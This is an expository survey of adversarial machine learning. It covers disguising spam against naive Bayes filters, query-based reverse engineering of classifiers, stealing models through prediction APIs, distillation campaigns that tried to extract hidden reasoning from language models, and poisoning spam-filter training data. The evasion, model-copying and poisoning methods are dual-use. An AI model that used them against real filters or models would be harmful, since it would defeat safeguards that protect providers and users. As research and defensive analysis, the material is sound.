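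minimise over δ: Σ wᵢⱼδᵢⱼ

subject to Σ gᵢⱼδᵢⱼ ≥ gap, with at most one change per feature

The spammer's problem is an integer program, because the spammer cannot make half a change. It is closely related to the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The spammer wants the set of changes with the lowest total cost that achieves the required reduction. Both problems are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly.

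Suppose the score must fall by 3 and the spammer has three changes to choose from:

| Change | Reduction | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

The spammer's best choice is A alone, at a cost of 2.5. B and C together would also work, but at a cost of 3. The obvious rule of starting with the change that gives the most reduction for its cost misses this optimum. Under that rule, the spammer would choose B, still need to lower the score by 1, and add A, for a total cost of 3.5.

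Dalvi and colleagues find the optimum by rounding the scores to whole steps and considering one feature at a time. In steps of 0.5, the message's score has to fall by 6, and A, B and C provide 6, 4 and 3. If only A is available, any reduction up to 6 costs 2.5. Once B is available too, reductions up to 4 cost 1, and reductions of 5 or 6 still cost 2.5. Using C for part of the 6 steps would cost 2, plus at least 1 for the other 3 steps, so the algorithm keeps the solution that costs 2.5. The work grows with the number of steps times the number of possible feature values, which is far less than trying every combination of changes would take.

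The spammer uses the disguise only if it costs less than the spammer gains by getting the message through. With a gain of 20 the spammer makes change A, and with a gain of 2 the spammer sends the message unaltered. The problem is easy when all changes cost the same, such as 1 per added word, because the spammer can add the strongest good words first.

### Working back to the original message

The spammer's disguises leave the proportion of spam and the statistics of legitimate mail as they were. They change only the probability of seeing a particular message x′ among the spam. The adversary-aware filter therefore replaces that one term in naive Bayes with

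P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes each spam message whose cheapest disguise is x′, if that disguise is worth its cost. It includes x′ itself only if the spammer would send x′ unaltered, either because naive Bayes already lets it through or because every disguise costs too much. In the mailing-list example, the filter adds the 2,000 unpadded pitches to the 10 that contained "linguistics" anyway. The odds that the padded pitch is spam rise from 0.5:1 to about 100:1, so the filter blocks it.

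Checking every possible original would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues proved a result that shortens the search. If x′ is the easiest disguise of some message, it is also the easiest disguise of any version in which the spammer has already made some of the changes. The filter can therefore undo changes one at a time, and if undoing one doesn't give a message whose easiest disguise is x′, it can ignore every combination that includes that change. In the experiments, it was enough to sum over the originals that differed from x′ by a single change, and the filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

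The formula also creates a weakness. If naive Bayes blocks a message that the spammer could easily disguise, the new filter assigns that message zero probability among spam, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. In the example, the unpadded pitch now gets through. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this helps some legitimate messages, which naive Bayes blocked and the new filter lets pass. But their experiments didn't test the weakness, because all the spam came from a spammer who uses the best disguise.

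### Results on Ling-Spam

Ling-Spam, one of their two test collections, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. In the first of three scenarios the spammer could add up to 20 words. In the second, each added character cost 0.1, which allowed 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table gives missed spam and false alarms for each false-alarm penalty:

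| Filter and mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, untouched | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, characters added | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, characters added | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
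| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

At the lowest penalty, naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 after the same attack, about as many as naive Bayes missed before it. It had little room to improve, because the spammer doesn't change the 94 messages that already get through, so working back to an original gives no new evidence against them. When the spammer used synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed fewer messages (408), but the adversary-aware filter missed more (164).

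Dalvi and colleagues report their main results as average payoffs, which can exaggerate small differences. At a penalty of 1,000, the counts in the table give an average payoff per message of about 0.54 for naive Bayes on untouched mail and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter on padded mail. Nearly all of that difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked. The drop in missed messages from 481 to 164 is much stronger evidence, though the defender knew exactly how the spammer would choose.

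### The repeated game

Spammers keep adapting to filters, so Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated game on the Ling-Spam dataset. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and added the words that seemed most effective against that model to its messages. The defender then used an adversary-aware filter based on the same model. This filter outperformed plain naive Bayes in every round, but the defender's average payoff kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

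This happened because the word weights swung from round to round. Suppose "syntax" is a strong good word in one round. The spammer adds it to many messages, so it becomes common in spam and the next model no longer treats it as good. The spammer then switches to other words, "syntax" disappears from spam, and the following model treats it as good again, so the spammer goes back to it. Each model learned only from the latest round's mail, without the padding from earlier rounds, which probably made the swings worse.

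*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved that a similar oscillation can occur in a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in class +1 and −0.3 in class −1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5. The classifier starts with a positive weight. The attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, so retraining makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the original data the other way, to 0.8 and −0.8, and retraining makes the weight positive again. If the data contain many features like this, the weights may never converge. The game has a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier gives these features no weight, but the players miss it because each responds only to the other's last move.

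A pure equilibrium may not exist if the attacker is penalized for each change. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studied such an attacker, who therefore moves only the points that can cross the boundary. This empties a strip on one side of the boundary. The defender's best reply is to assign the strip to the other class, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and theirs to their own attacker, who shifts every point even when the shift achieves nothing. Dalvi's spammer is also penalized for each change, and the mailing-list example cycles for the same reason as Pinot's game.

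### What each side has to know

The analysis assumes each side knows the other's payoffs and costs, and that the spammer also knows the trained filter, including every word weight. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, but thought each player could usually make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied attackers who learn about it by sending queries.

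A rough guess at the spammer's costs may not be enough. In the example with three changes, suppose the defender believes A costs 3.5 when it costs 2.5. The defender would expect the spammer to choose B and C, at a total cost of 3, and would count the original message as evidence against the wrong disguise. The message with change A would arrive without that extra evidence against it and might get through. The same can happen if the defender underestimates how many words a spammer is willing to add.

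The spammer in the one-move game doesn't expect the filter to adapt. One who did could send the undisguised pitch, which the adversary-aware filter lets through. In the repeated game the spammer does react, but only by treating each new filter as another naive Bayes model. Dalvi and colleagues found that these models performed about as well as the filters they approximated, which makes the simplification reasonable for predicting the filter's classifications but doesn't show that the spammer's attack was the best one available.

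The third assumption is that the training data are clean. The filter must be trained on undisguised spam, but Lowd and Meek's filters had been trained on spam that already contained random words. If the training mail includes disguised messages, the filter treats them as originals and calculates how a spammer would disguise them again. It also has no protection against someone who deliberately corrupts the training data.

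### Adversarial risk analysis

In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) wanted to keep Dalvi's idea of working back to the original message without assuming that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that all players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising only one side, here the defender, who uses probabilities to describe their uncertainty about the attacker and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

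For a filter, this means replacing a yes-or-no prediction with a probability. In Dalvi's formula, an original message x either turns into x′ or doesn't. Naveiro and colleagues weight each possible original by q(x → x′), the defender's probability that a spammer who starts with x will send x′:

P(x′|spam) = Σ q(x → x′) P(x|spam)

To estimate q, the defender simulates many spammers. Each simulated spammer has randomly drawn gains, costs, willingness to take risks and beliefs about the chance of getting caught, and chooses the best disguise given those values. If 700 of 1,000 simulated spammers turn x into x′, the estimate of q is 0.7.

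In the mailing-list example, a defender who thinks the spammer pads with probability 90% would expect 1,810 padded spam messages and 200 unpadded ones. The odds of spam are then about 90 to 1 for the padded pitch and 20 to 1 for the unpadded one, so the filter blocks both. It would block both at any estimated probability of padding between 5% and about 97%. A rough estimate of the spammer's plans is therefore enough, and the weakness in Dalvi's filter appears only when the defender is almost certain of them.

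Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on several email collections with a spammer who could add at most two good words. On Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed all the spam under attack, while a faster, approximate version of their filter missed 5.7%, with about the same rate of false alarms. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, the share of missed spam fell from 60.1% to 18.7%, and false alarms fell from 6.6% to 3.7%.

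An undefended filter is easy to beat, so their comparison with a filter that assumes common knowledge is more informative. They varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of getting caught. When it was close to what the defender had assumed, the two filters performed about equally well, though the new one lost accuracy if the defender assumed too much uncertainty. When the estimate was far off, the common-knowledge filter's accuracy fell more, while the new filter's stayed above 87%. This supports modelling uncertainty, but the test varied only one of the spammer's characteristics, and the defender's beliefs about the others were centred on the true values.

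The spammer's estimate of getting caught is also the hardest part to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects him to do, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by starting from the filter's own probability that the message is spam and adding some uncertainty. The standard alternative in game theory is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information but all players agree on the probabilities of what it might be. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, object that spammers and defenders have no reason to agree on those probabilities. But Bayesian games can be easier to solve. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, showed that a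 few parameters describe all the equilibria of one such game, in which the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective, even though the number of possible classifiers is enormous.

The simulation takes a lot of computation because the filter has to repeat it for each possible original of each incoming message. With n words and no limits on the spammer, there are 2ⁿ possible originals. Sampling half of them made the filter about twice as fast in the median case and reduced its accuracy on Spambase only from 91.9% to 90.5%. The first version also required a model of how each class generates its messages, as naive Bayes provides, and could handle only two classes. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) removed both restrictions by sampling plausible originals and averaging an ordinary classifier's outputs over them.

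A defender can base beliefs about the attacker on past attacks. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proved that a defender cannot identify the attacker of a linear classifier from those attacks alone. For any attack, and any assumptions about two of the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and objective, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. In the paper's experiments, though, defences built on an inferred attacker achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the real one. A defender can be wrong about the attacker's motives and still predict the next attack well. However, the method needs both the original and altered inputs, and a spam filter usually receives only the disguised message.

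## Finding a filter's weak points by sending it queries

Dalvi's spammer knows every weight in the filter, so he can compute the disguise that takes the least effort. Real spammers usually have to learn about the filter by sending it test messages. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how close such a spammer can get to the least-effort disguise, and how many test messages this takes. Their earlier study of good words compared practical search methods, and *Adversarial Learning* adds proofs that cover every linear filter.

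### The reverse-engineering problem

Lowd and Meek call the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker can submit any input x to the classifier c, but learns only whether c blocks or accepts it. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and starts with one blocked input and one accepted input. There is also an ideal input xᵃ, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and a cost function that measures how far any other input falls short of it. A linear cost function has the form

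a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, would probably cost more than removing most other words. A uniform cost function sets every aᵢ to 1. If the filter records only which words occur, the uniform cost is the number of words added or removed.

The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts:

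MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x that c accepts

The attacker succeeds within a factor k by finding an accepted input whose cost is at most k × MAC. If the MAC is 10 changed words and k is 2, any accepted message with up to 20 changed words is good enough. A family of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always achieves this with polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the space needed to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs. This rules out trying all 2ⁿ possible messages, where n is the number of features.

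ACRE has a different goal from the standard theory of learning a classifier, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC learner succeeds by predicting the right class for most inputs drawn from some probability distribution. An ACRE attacker needs only one input that gets through and serves the attack well. This is often easier, but it can be harder. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts just two of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Someone who predicts that it blocks everything will almost never be wrong on inputs chosen at random. But an attacker who starts with the less useful of the two accepted inputs can find the more useful one only by luck or by trying exponentially many others.

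### Line searches on continuous features

When the features of a linear classifier are continuous, the attacker can learn its weights almost exactly. As in the search for good words, the attacker changes the blocked input's features one at a time to match the accepted input, until the classifier's decision changes. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then repeatedly halves the interval between that feature's old and new values to find a point almost exactly on the decision boundary.

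Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so the attacker can treat the size of this first weight as 1. Moving the feature by one unit then produces an accepted input that scores 1 below the threshold. From there, the attacker changes each other feature on its own, in growing steps, until the classifier blocks the input, and then narrows down the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the second feature has to rise by 0.25 to reach the threshold, its weight is 4, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the third feature has to rise by 2, its weight is 0.5. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold, so a precise estimate takes few queries.

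An attacker who knows the weights needs to change only one feature, the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the ideal input scores 6 above the threshold, and the three features have weights of 1, 4 and 0.5 and cost 0.5, 3 and 1 per unit to change. Per unit of cost, changing the first feature lowers the score by 2, the second by 1.33 and the third by 0.5. The lowest-cost way to reach the threshold is therefore to change the first feature by six units, at a cost of 3. Lowd and Meek therefore proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs, for any ε above 0.

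The proof depends on the attacker being able to change a feature by any amount, with the same penalty for each unit of change. Dalvi's spammer can make each change only once, so he may have to combine several, and choosing which ones is a knapsack problem.

### Words that are present or absent

A line search doesn't work on a Boolean feature, such as whether a word occurs, because the feature has no intermediate values. To show that a word matters, the attacker must find two messages that differ only in that word and receive different verdicts. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, although checking a proposed pair takes only two queries.

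The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given target. For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 17, the filter has four words with these weights, a fifth word with a weight of 0.5, and a threshold of 17. The fifth word can change the verdict only if the other words in the message add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. With a threshold of 16, no combination works, so the fifth word never matters. Finding out whether it matters therefore means solving the subset-sum problem, which is hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

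This doesn't protect the filter, because the attacker can find a disguise that needs few changes without knowing which words matter. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists the ways it differs from the ideal one. It undoes any single change that isn't needed to get past the filter, then tries to replace two changes with one new one. Each successful step lowers the uniform cost by 1, and the algorithm stops when neither kind of step produces a message the filter accepts.

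For example, suppose the ideal spam message scores 10 above the threshold, and the attacker has an accepted version with five added words. The attacker sees only the verdicts, not the scores:

| Step | Added words and their weights | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | meeting −4, budget −3, minutes −2, agenda −2, free +1 | −10 | 5 |
| Remove "free" | meeting −4, budget −3, minutes −2, agenda −2 | −11 | 4 |
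| Replace "minutes" and "agenda" with "lunch" | meeting −4, budget −3, lunch −3 | −10 | 3 |

Suppose the only other useful words are "thesis" and "seminar", each with a weight of −5. The attacker cannot remove any of the three remaining words. Replacing two of them with "thesis" leaves at best −4 − 5 = −9, so the filter blocks the message. The algorithm stops with three word changes, although "thesis" and "seminar" together would have needed only two. It would have found that pair if it had tried "thesis" before "lunch".

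The final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the smallest disguise takes m changes. Together they lower the score by at least 10, so the strongest lowers it by at least 10/m. Suppose also that the current message has more than 2m changes and needs all of them. If any one is removed, at least 2m remain, and together they lower the score by less than 10. They form at least m pairs, so the weakest pair lowers the score by less than 10/m. The attacker can replace that pair with the strongest change from the smallest disguise, so the algorithm cannot have finished. (If the two messages share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.) Linear classifiers with Boolean features are therefore ACRE 2-learnable, though only when all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

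### The experiment on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages as in their study of good words. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could add or remove only words from a given list. One list contained 23,000 dictionary words, another the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and a third 1,000 random English words. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each run from one legitimate email and one spam email. This version of the algorithm saved queries by recording which changes had failed and testing far fewer pairs.

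| Word list and filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
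| Random, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result in every setting was 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee of 2. Maximum entropy was again easier to beat.

These figures exclude runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, the attacker never found two messages that differed in one feature and received different verdicts. The attacker could swap words only in the body, and sometimes the other features alone decided the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought an attacker could get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

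### Too many queries and a moving target

Spammers might not be willing to send 261,000 test messages to disguise one advertisement, though Lowd and Meek called the number reasonable in a poster about the work and suggested running the queries in parallel. They had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. Restricting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the median number of queries for naive Bayes by about 90%, but the attacker had to change 11 more words. Their study of good words had found useful lists with a few thousand test messages, although without any guarantee about how many words the spammer would have to change.

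The filter may also change during the search. At one message per second, 261,000 queries take three days, during which a provider that retrains daily would have replaced the filter twice. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of one version of a filter would help against the next. In their retraining experiment, the updated filters caught the padded messages, which suggests that a specific list of words can quickly stop working. But an attacker who has found one good disguise could start the next search from it, which might make that search much shorter.

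A defender could also switch at random between several filters, so that the answers to an attacker's queries do not all reflect the same boundary. This reduces accuracy, because some of the filters will be less accurate than the best one. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises an analysis of this trade-off, which found that the defender usually did best by either choosing among the filters with equal probability, regardless of their accuracy, or not randomising at all.

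### Evasion without learning the boundary

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker first learns all the weights and then computes the disguise. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) showed that the attacker can skip the first step, and can evade a classifier even when learning its boundary is not feasible. The paper studied classifiers for which either the blocked or the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, as it does in a disc but not in a crescent. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. Learning the boundary of a convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

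Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is linear. The attacker starts at the ideal input and raises or lowers one feature at a time by an amount that costs C. With D features, this gives 2D test points. If the classifier blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks everything between them, which includes every input that costs C or less. The MAC must then be higher than C. If the classifier accepts one of them, the attacker has found an input that gets through at cost C, and can ignore every direction in which the classifier blocked the test point.

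Repeating the test with other values of C narrows the range. If the attacker knows that the MAC lies between 1 and 16, five rounds are enough to get within 10% of it. With 1,000 features, that takes at most 10,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also developed a version that alternates between searching one direction in depth and checking the others. In the worst case, it needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method, even against linear classifiers.

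The search is harder if the accepted region is the convex one, because the accepted input closest to the attacker's original may differ from it in several features. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk to sample points from the accepted region, cut away a part that cannot contain a closer accepted input, and repeat. The number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features, which is polynomial but suggests something like 10 billion queries for 100 features.

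How the attacker measures the size of a change matters just as much. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker uses straight-line distance, no algorithm limited to polynomially many queries can always find a change within a fixed percentage of the minimum. With 100 features, getting within 10% takes more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case. A sphere bulges out between the test points, so the attacker has to check an enormous number of directions to rule out a smaller change. This result limits only an attacker who needs a nearly minimal change.

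Nelson and colleagues presented their algorithms as tools for analysts and listed several obstacles to using them in a real attack. The algorithms can query any combination of feature values, but a spammer has to send an email that produces those values. The attacker may not know all the features, and the answers may be unreliable. The queries are also easy to recognise, since they are all variations on the message the attacker wants to send. It remained an open question whether the search would work against a classifier that learns from the queries.

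### Copying models behind prediction services

Lowd and Meek's line search produces a copy of a linear classifier as a by-product, and the copy can be valuable. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML ran online services that trained models on customers' data and answered queries about new inputs. Some let a model's owner charge others for each query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a customer could often copy such a model after a modest number of queries and stop paying.

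The services made this easy by returning a confidence value with each answer. For logistic regression, the confidence is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), which rearranges to

log[p/(1 − p)] = w·x + β

The log-odds of each answer give a linear equation in the unknown weights and the offset β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it. Suppose a model with one feature returns 0.119 for x = 0 and 0.731 for x = 1. The log-odds are −2 and 1, so β is −2 and the weight is 3.

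Copying a two-class logistic regression model this way took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML. They copied one Amazon model with 1,485 queries, which cost 15 cents, and a BigML decision tree with 1,150 queries.

If a service returns only the class and withholds confidence values, copying its model takes more queries but is still possible. The attacker then sees only the class, as in Lowd and Meek's attack. When Tramèr and colleagues ran that attack on the same logistic regression models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. Another method trains a copy on the answers received so far, queries the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and trains it again. It reached 99% agreement with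 the originals after 827 queries on average. It also copied SVMs with a radial basis function kernel to over 99% agreement with about 2,050 queries, but small neural networks took over 100,000.

### Copying language models

A large language model has far too many parameters to recover this way, but someone can reproduce some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Anthropic's language model, Claude, without permission. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and used network addresses and other account data to attribute them to the laboratories.

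Those trying to copy a model particularly want its reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, because it can contain information that the answer leaves out. Developers therefore often hide it from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt, begun in July, to extract this hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI linked the activity to more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose models were targeted, and they have not published the logs outsiders would need to check who was responsible.

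Both companies have since strengthened their defences. IBTimes UK reports an early estimate by Anthropic that new safeguards cut the amount of data harvested by between 90% and 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

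Someone trying to copy a model whose reasoning is hidden can still train on its ordinary answers. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an OpenAI experiment that trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on the answers and summaries that a normal user sees. After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation.

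## Corrupting the training data of spam filters and network detectors

Most spam filters retrain on new mail, and spammers write some of that mail, so they can poison the training data. Poisoning can change the filter's rule, whereas querying the filter only reveals information about it. Learning theorists had studied corrupted training data long before anyone tried to poison a spam filter.

### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

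In 1985 Leslie Valiant, who had introduced PAC learning a year earlier, described a version with malicious training examples. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − β. With probability β, an adversary supplies anything at all, knowing the true rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

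β < ε/(1 + ε)

To keep the error to 5%, the share of malicious examples must stay below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. This limit holds for almost any family of rules and for every learning algorithm, so more data or computation doesn't raise it.

The proof constructs two different rules that could each be true and that lead to the same training data. Suppose a designer has 105 messages labelled as spam and 105 labelled as legitimate. Each group contains 5 messages about watches, 5 about mortgages and 95 whose class is obvious. If watch messages are spam and mortgage messages are legitimate, the attacker planted the mortgage messages in the spam group and the watch messages in the legitimate group. If the rule is the reverse, the attacker planted the others. The data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which rule is true. A filter that guesses wrong misclassifies 5 of every 100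 genuine messages, and the attacker needs to plant only 5 of every 105 training examples, or 4.8%, to cause this.

The filter could classify each message about watches or mortgages by a coin toss. It would be wrong about 2.5% of genuine messages, whichever rule is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that learners can always halve the error in this way with a reasonable number of examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no learner can reduce it further.

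Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate than random ones. Some learners can cope with randomly flipped labels at any rate below one half. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can reach error ε despite malicious errors if their rate, β, is below ε/4, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. For an error of 5%, that allows just under 1.25% of the examples to be malicious. The result requires a family of rules that includes the true one, and finding the best rule may take impractically long. Real spam filters had neither such a family nor a practical way to find the best rule.

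### Common words in every spam message

Spammers were already adding ordinary English words to get individual messages past filters. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) asked what would happen to legitimate mail containing the same words if spammers put them into all their messages and users trained their filters on the result.

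They used the Ling-Spam collection, which Dalvi and colleagues also used, and a list of the 1,000 most common English words. They added 2 random words from the list to the subject line and 100 to the body of every spam message, in both the training and the test data. The collection already contained 982 of the 1,000 words, and these made up 43% of its text.

The precision of a filter is the share of the messages it blocks that really are spam. The attack lowered precision from 84.7% to 67.1% for a naive Bayes filter, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for a version that ignored uninformative words. After the attack, both filters caught every spam message, slightly more than before. These figures imply that the number of legitimate messages blocked, out of 2,412, rose from roughly 87 to 235 for the first filter and from roughly 28 to 88 for the second.

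Stern and colleagues did not expect spammers to do this, because the added words make the spammers' own mail easier to catch and the attack works only if all the biggest spammers take part. A spammer who left the words out would get more mail through than the others. Stern and colleagues compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Also, filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would change slowly.

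As a defence, they proposed moving scores towards neutral for words that a stranger could guess, while leaving the scores for names and personal interests unchanged. This relies on the same private vocabulary that Graham had expected to protect his filter from padding.

### The SpamBayes formula

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that far fewer messages could ruin SpamBayes. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body but no headers, and that the victim trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The second assumption is realistic, since a careful user would correctly label the messages as spam. It also limits the attacker, who could do other kinds of damage if the victim trained on some of the messages as legitimate.

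SpamBayes divides each message into tokens, most of which are words. Suppose the training mail contains N_S spam messages and N_H legitimate ones, and the token w occurs in N_S(w) and N_H(w) of them. The raw score of the token is the same ratio as the spam probability in Graham's filter:

P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)]

Scores based on few messages are unreliable, so the filter pulls them towards a default value x:

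f(w) = [s·x + N(w)·P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, and s is the strength of the pull. To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines those scores into one number between 0 and 1, using the statistician Ronald Fisher's method for combining significance tests. By default, it labels a message legitimate if this number is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

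Suppose a user has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "quarterly" occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so its raw score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word and the user trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack on a common word such as "meeting", found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. A few attack messages can thus turn a rare word from evidence of legitimate mail into evidence of spam, and many of the words that best identify a person's legitimate mail are rare.

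The attacker never loses by putting another word into an attack message. The extra word gets a higher score, the scores of all other words stay the same, and a higher token score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. (Sending an extra message is different. It increases N_S, which slightly lowers the scores of words that the message doesn't contain.)

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. The attacker wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that the victim turns it off and sees the spam. In a focused attack, the attacker wants to block a particular message and needs to include only the words in that message. For example, a company competing for a contract could send the customer spam that mentions its rivals, their products and their employees, so that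 the filter blocks the rivals' bids.

### Results of the two attacks

Nelson and colleagues tested dictionary attacks on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on email from the energy company Enron. One attack used the 98,568 words of a spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet posts and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training data, the Usenet attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

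Kearns and Li's argument implies an unavoidable error of only about 1% when 1% of the training examples are malicious. Most of the damage therefore came from the way SpamBayes learns. The filter scores each word separately, and one message can change the scores of 90,000 words.

The figure of 1% also understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues point out that with 204 attack messages, 2% of the total, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original collection, and the spelling-dictionary version 7 times as many. Each attack message was therefore about 300 times as long as an average message. They argue that people notice the number of messages more readily than their length. That may be true of users, but a program can easily recognise a message with 90,000 different words.

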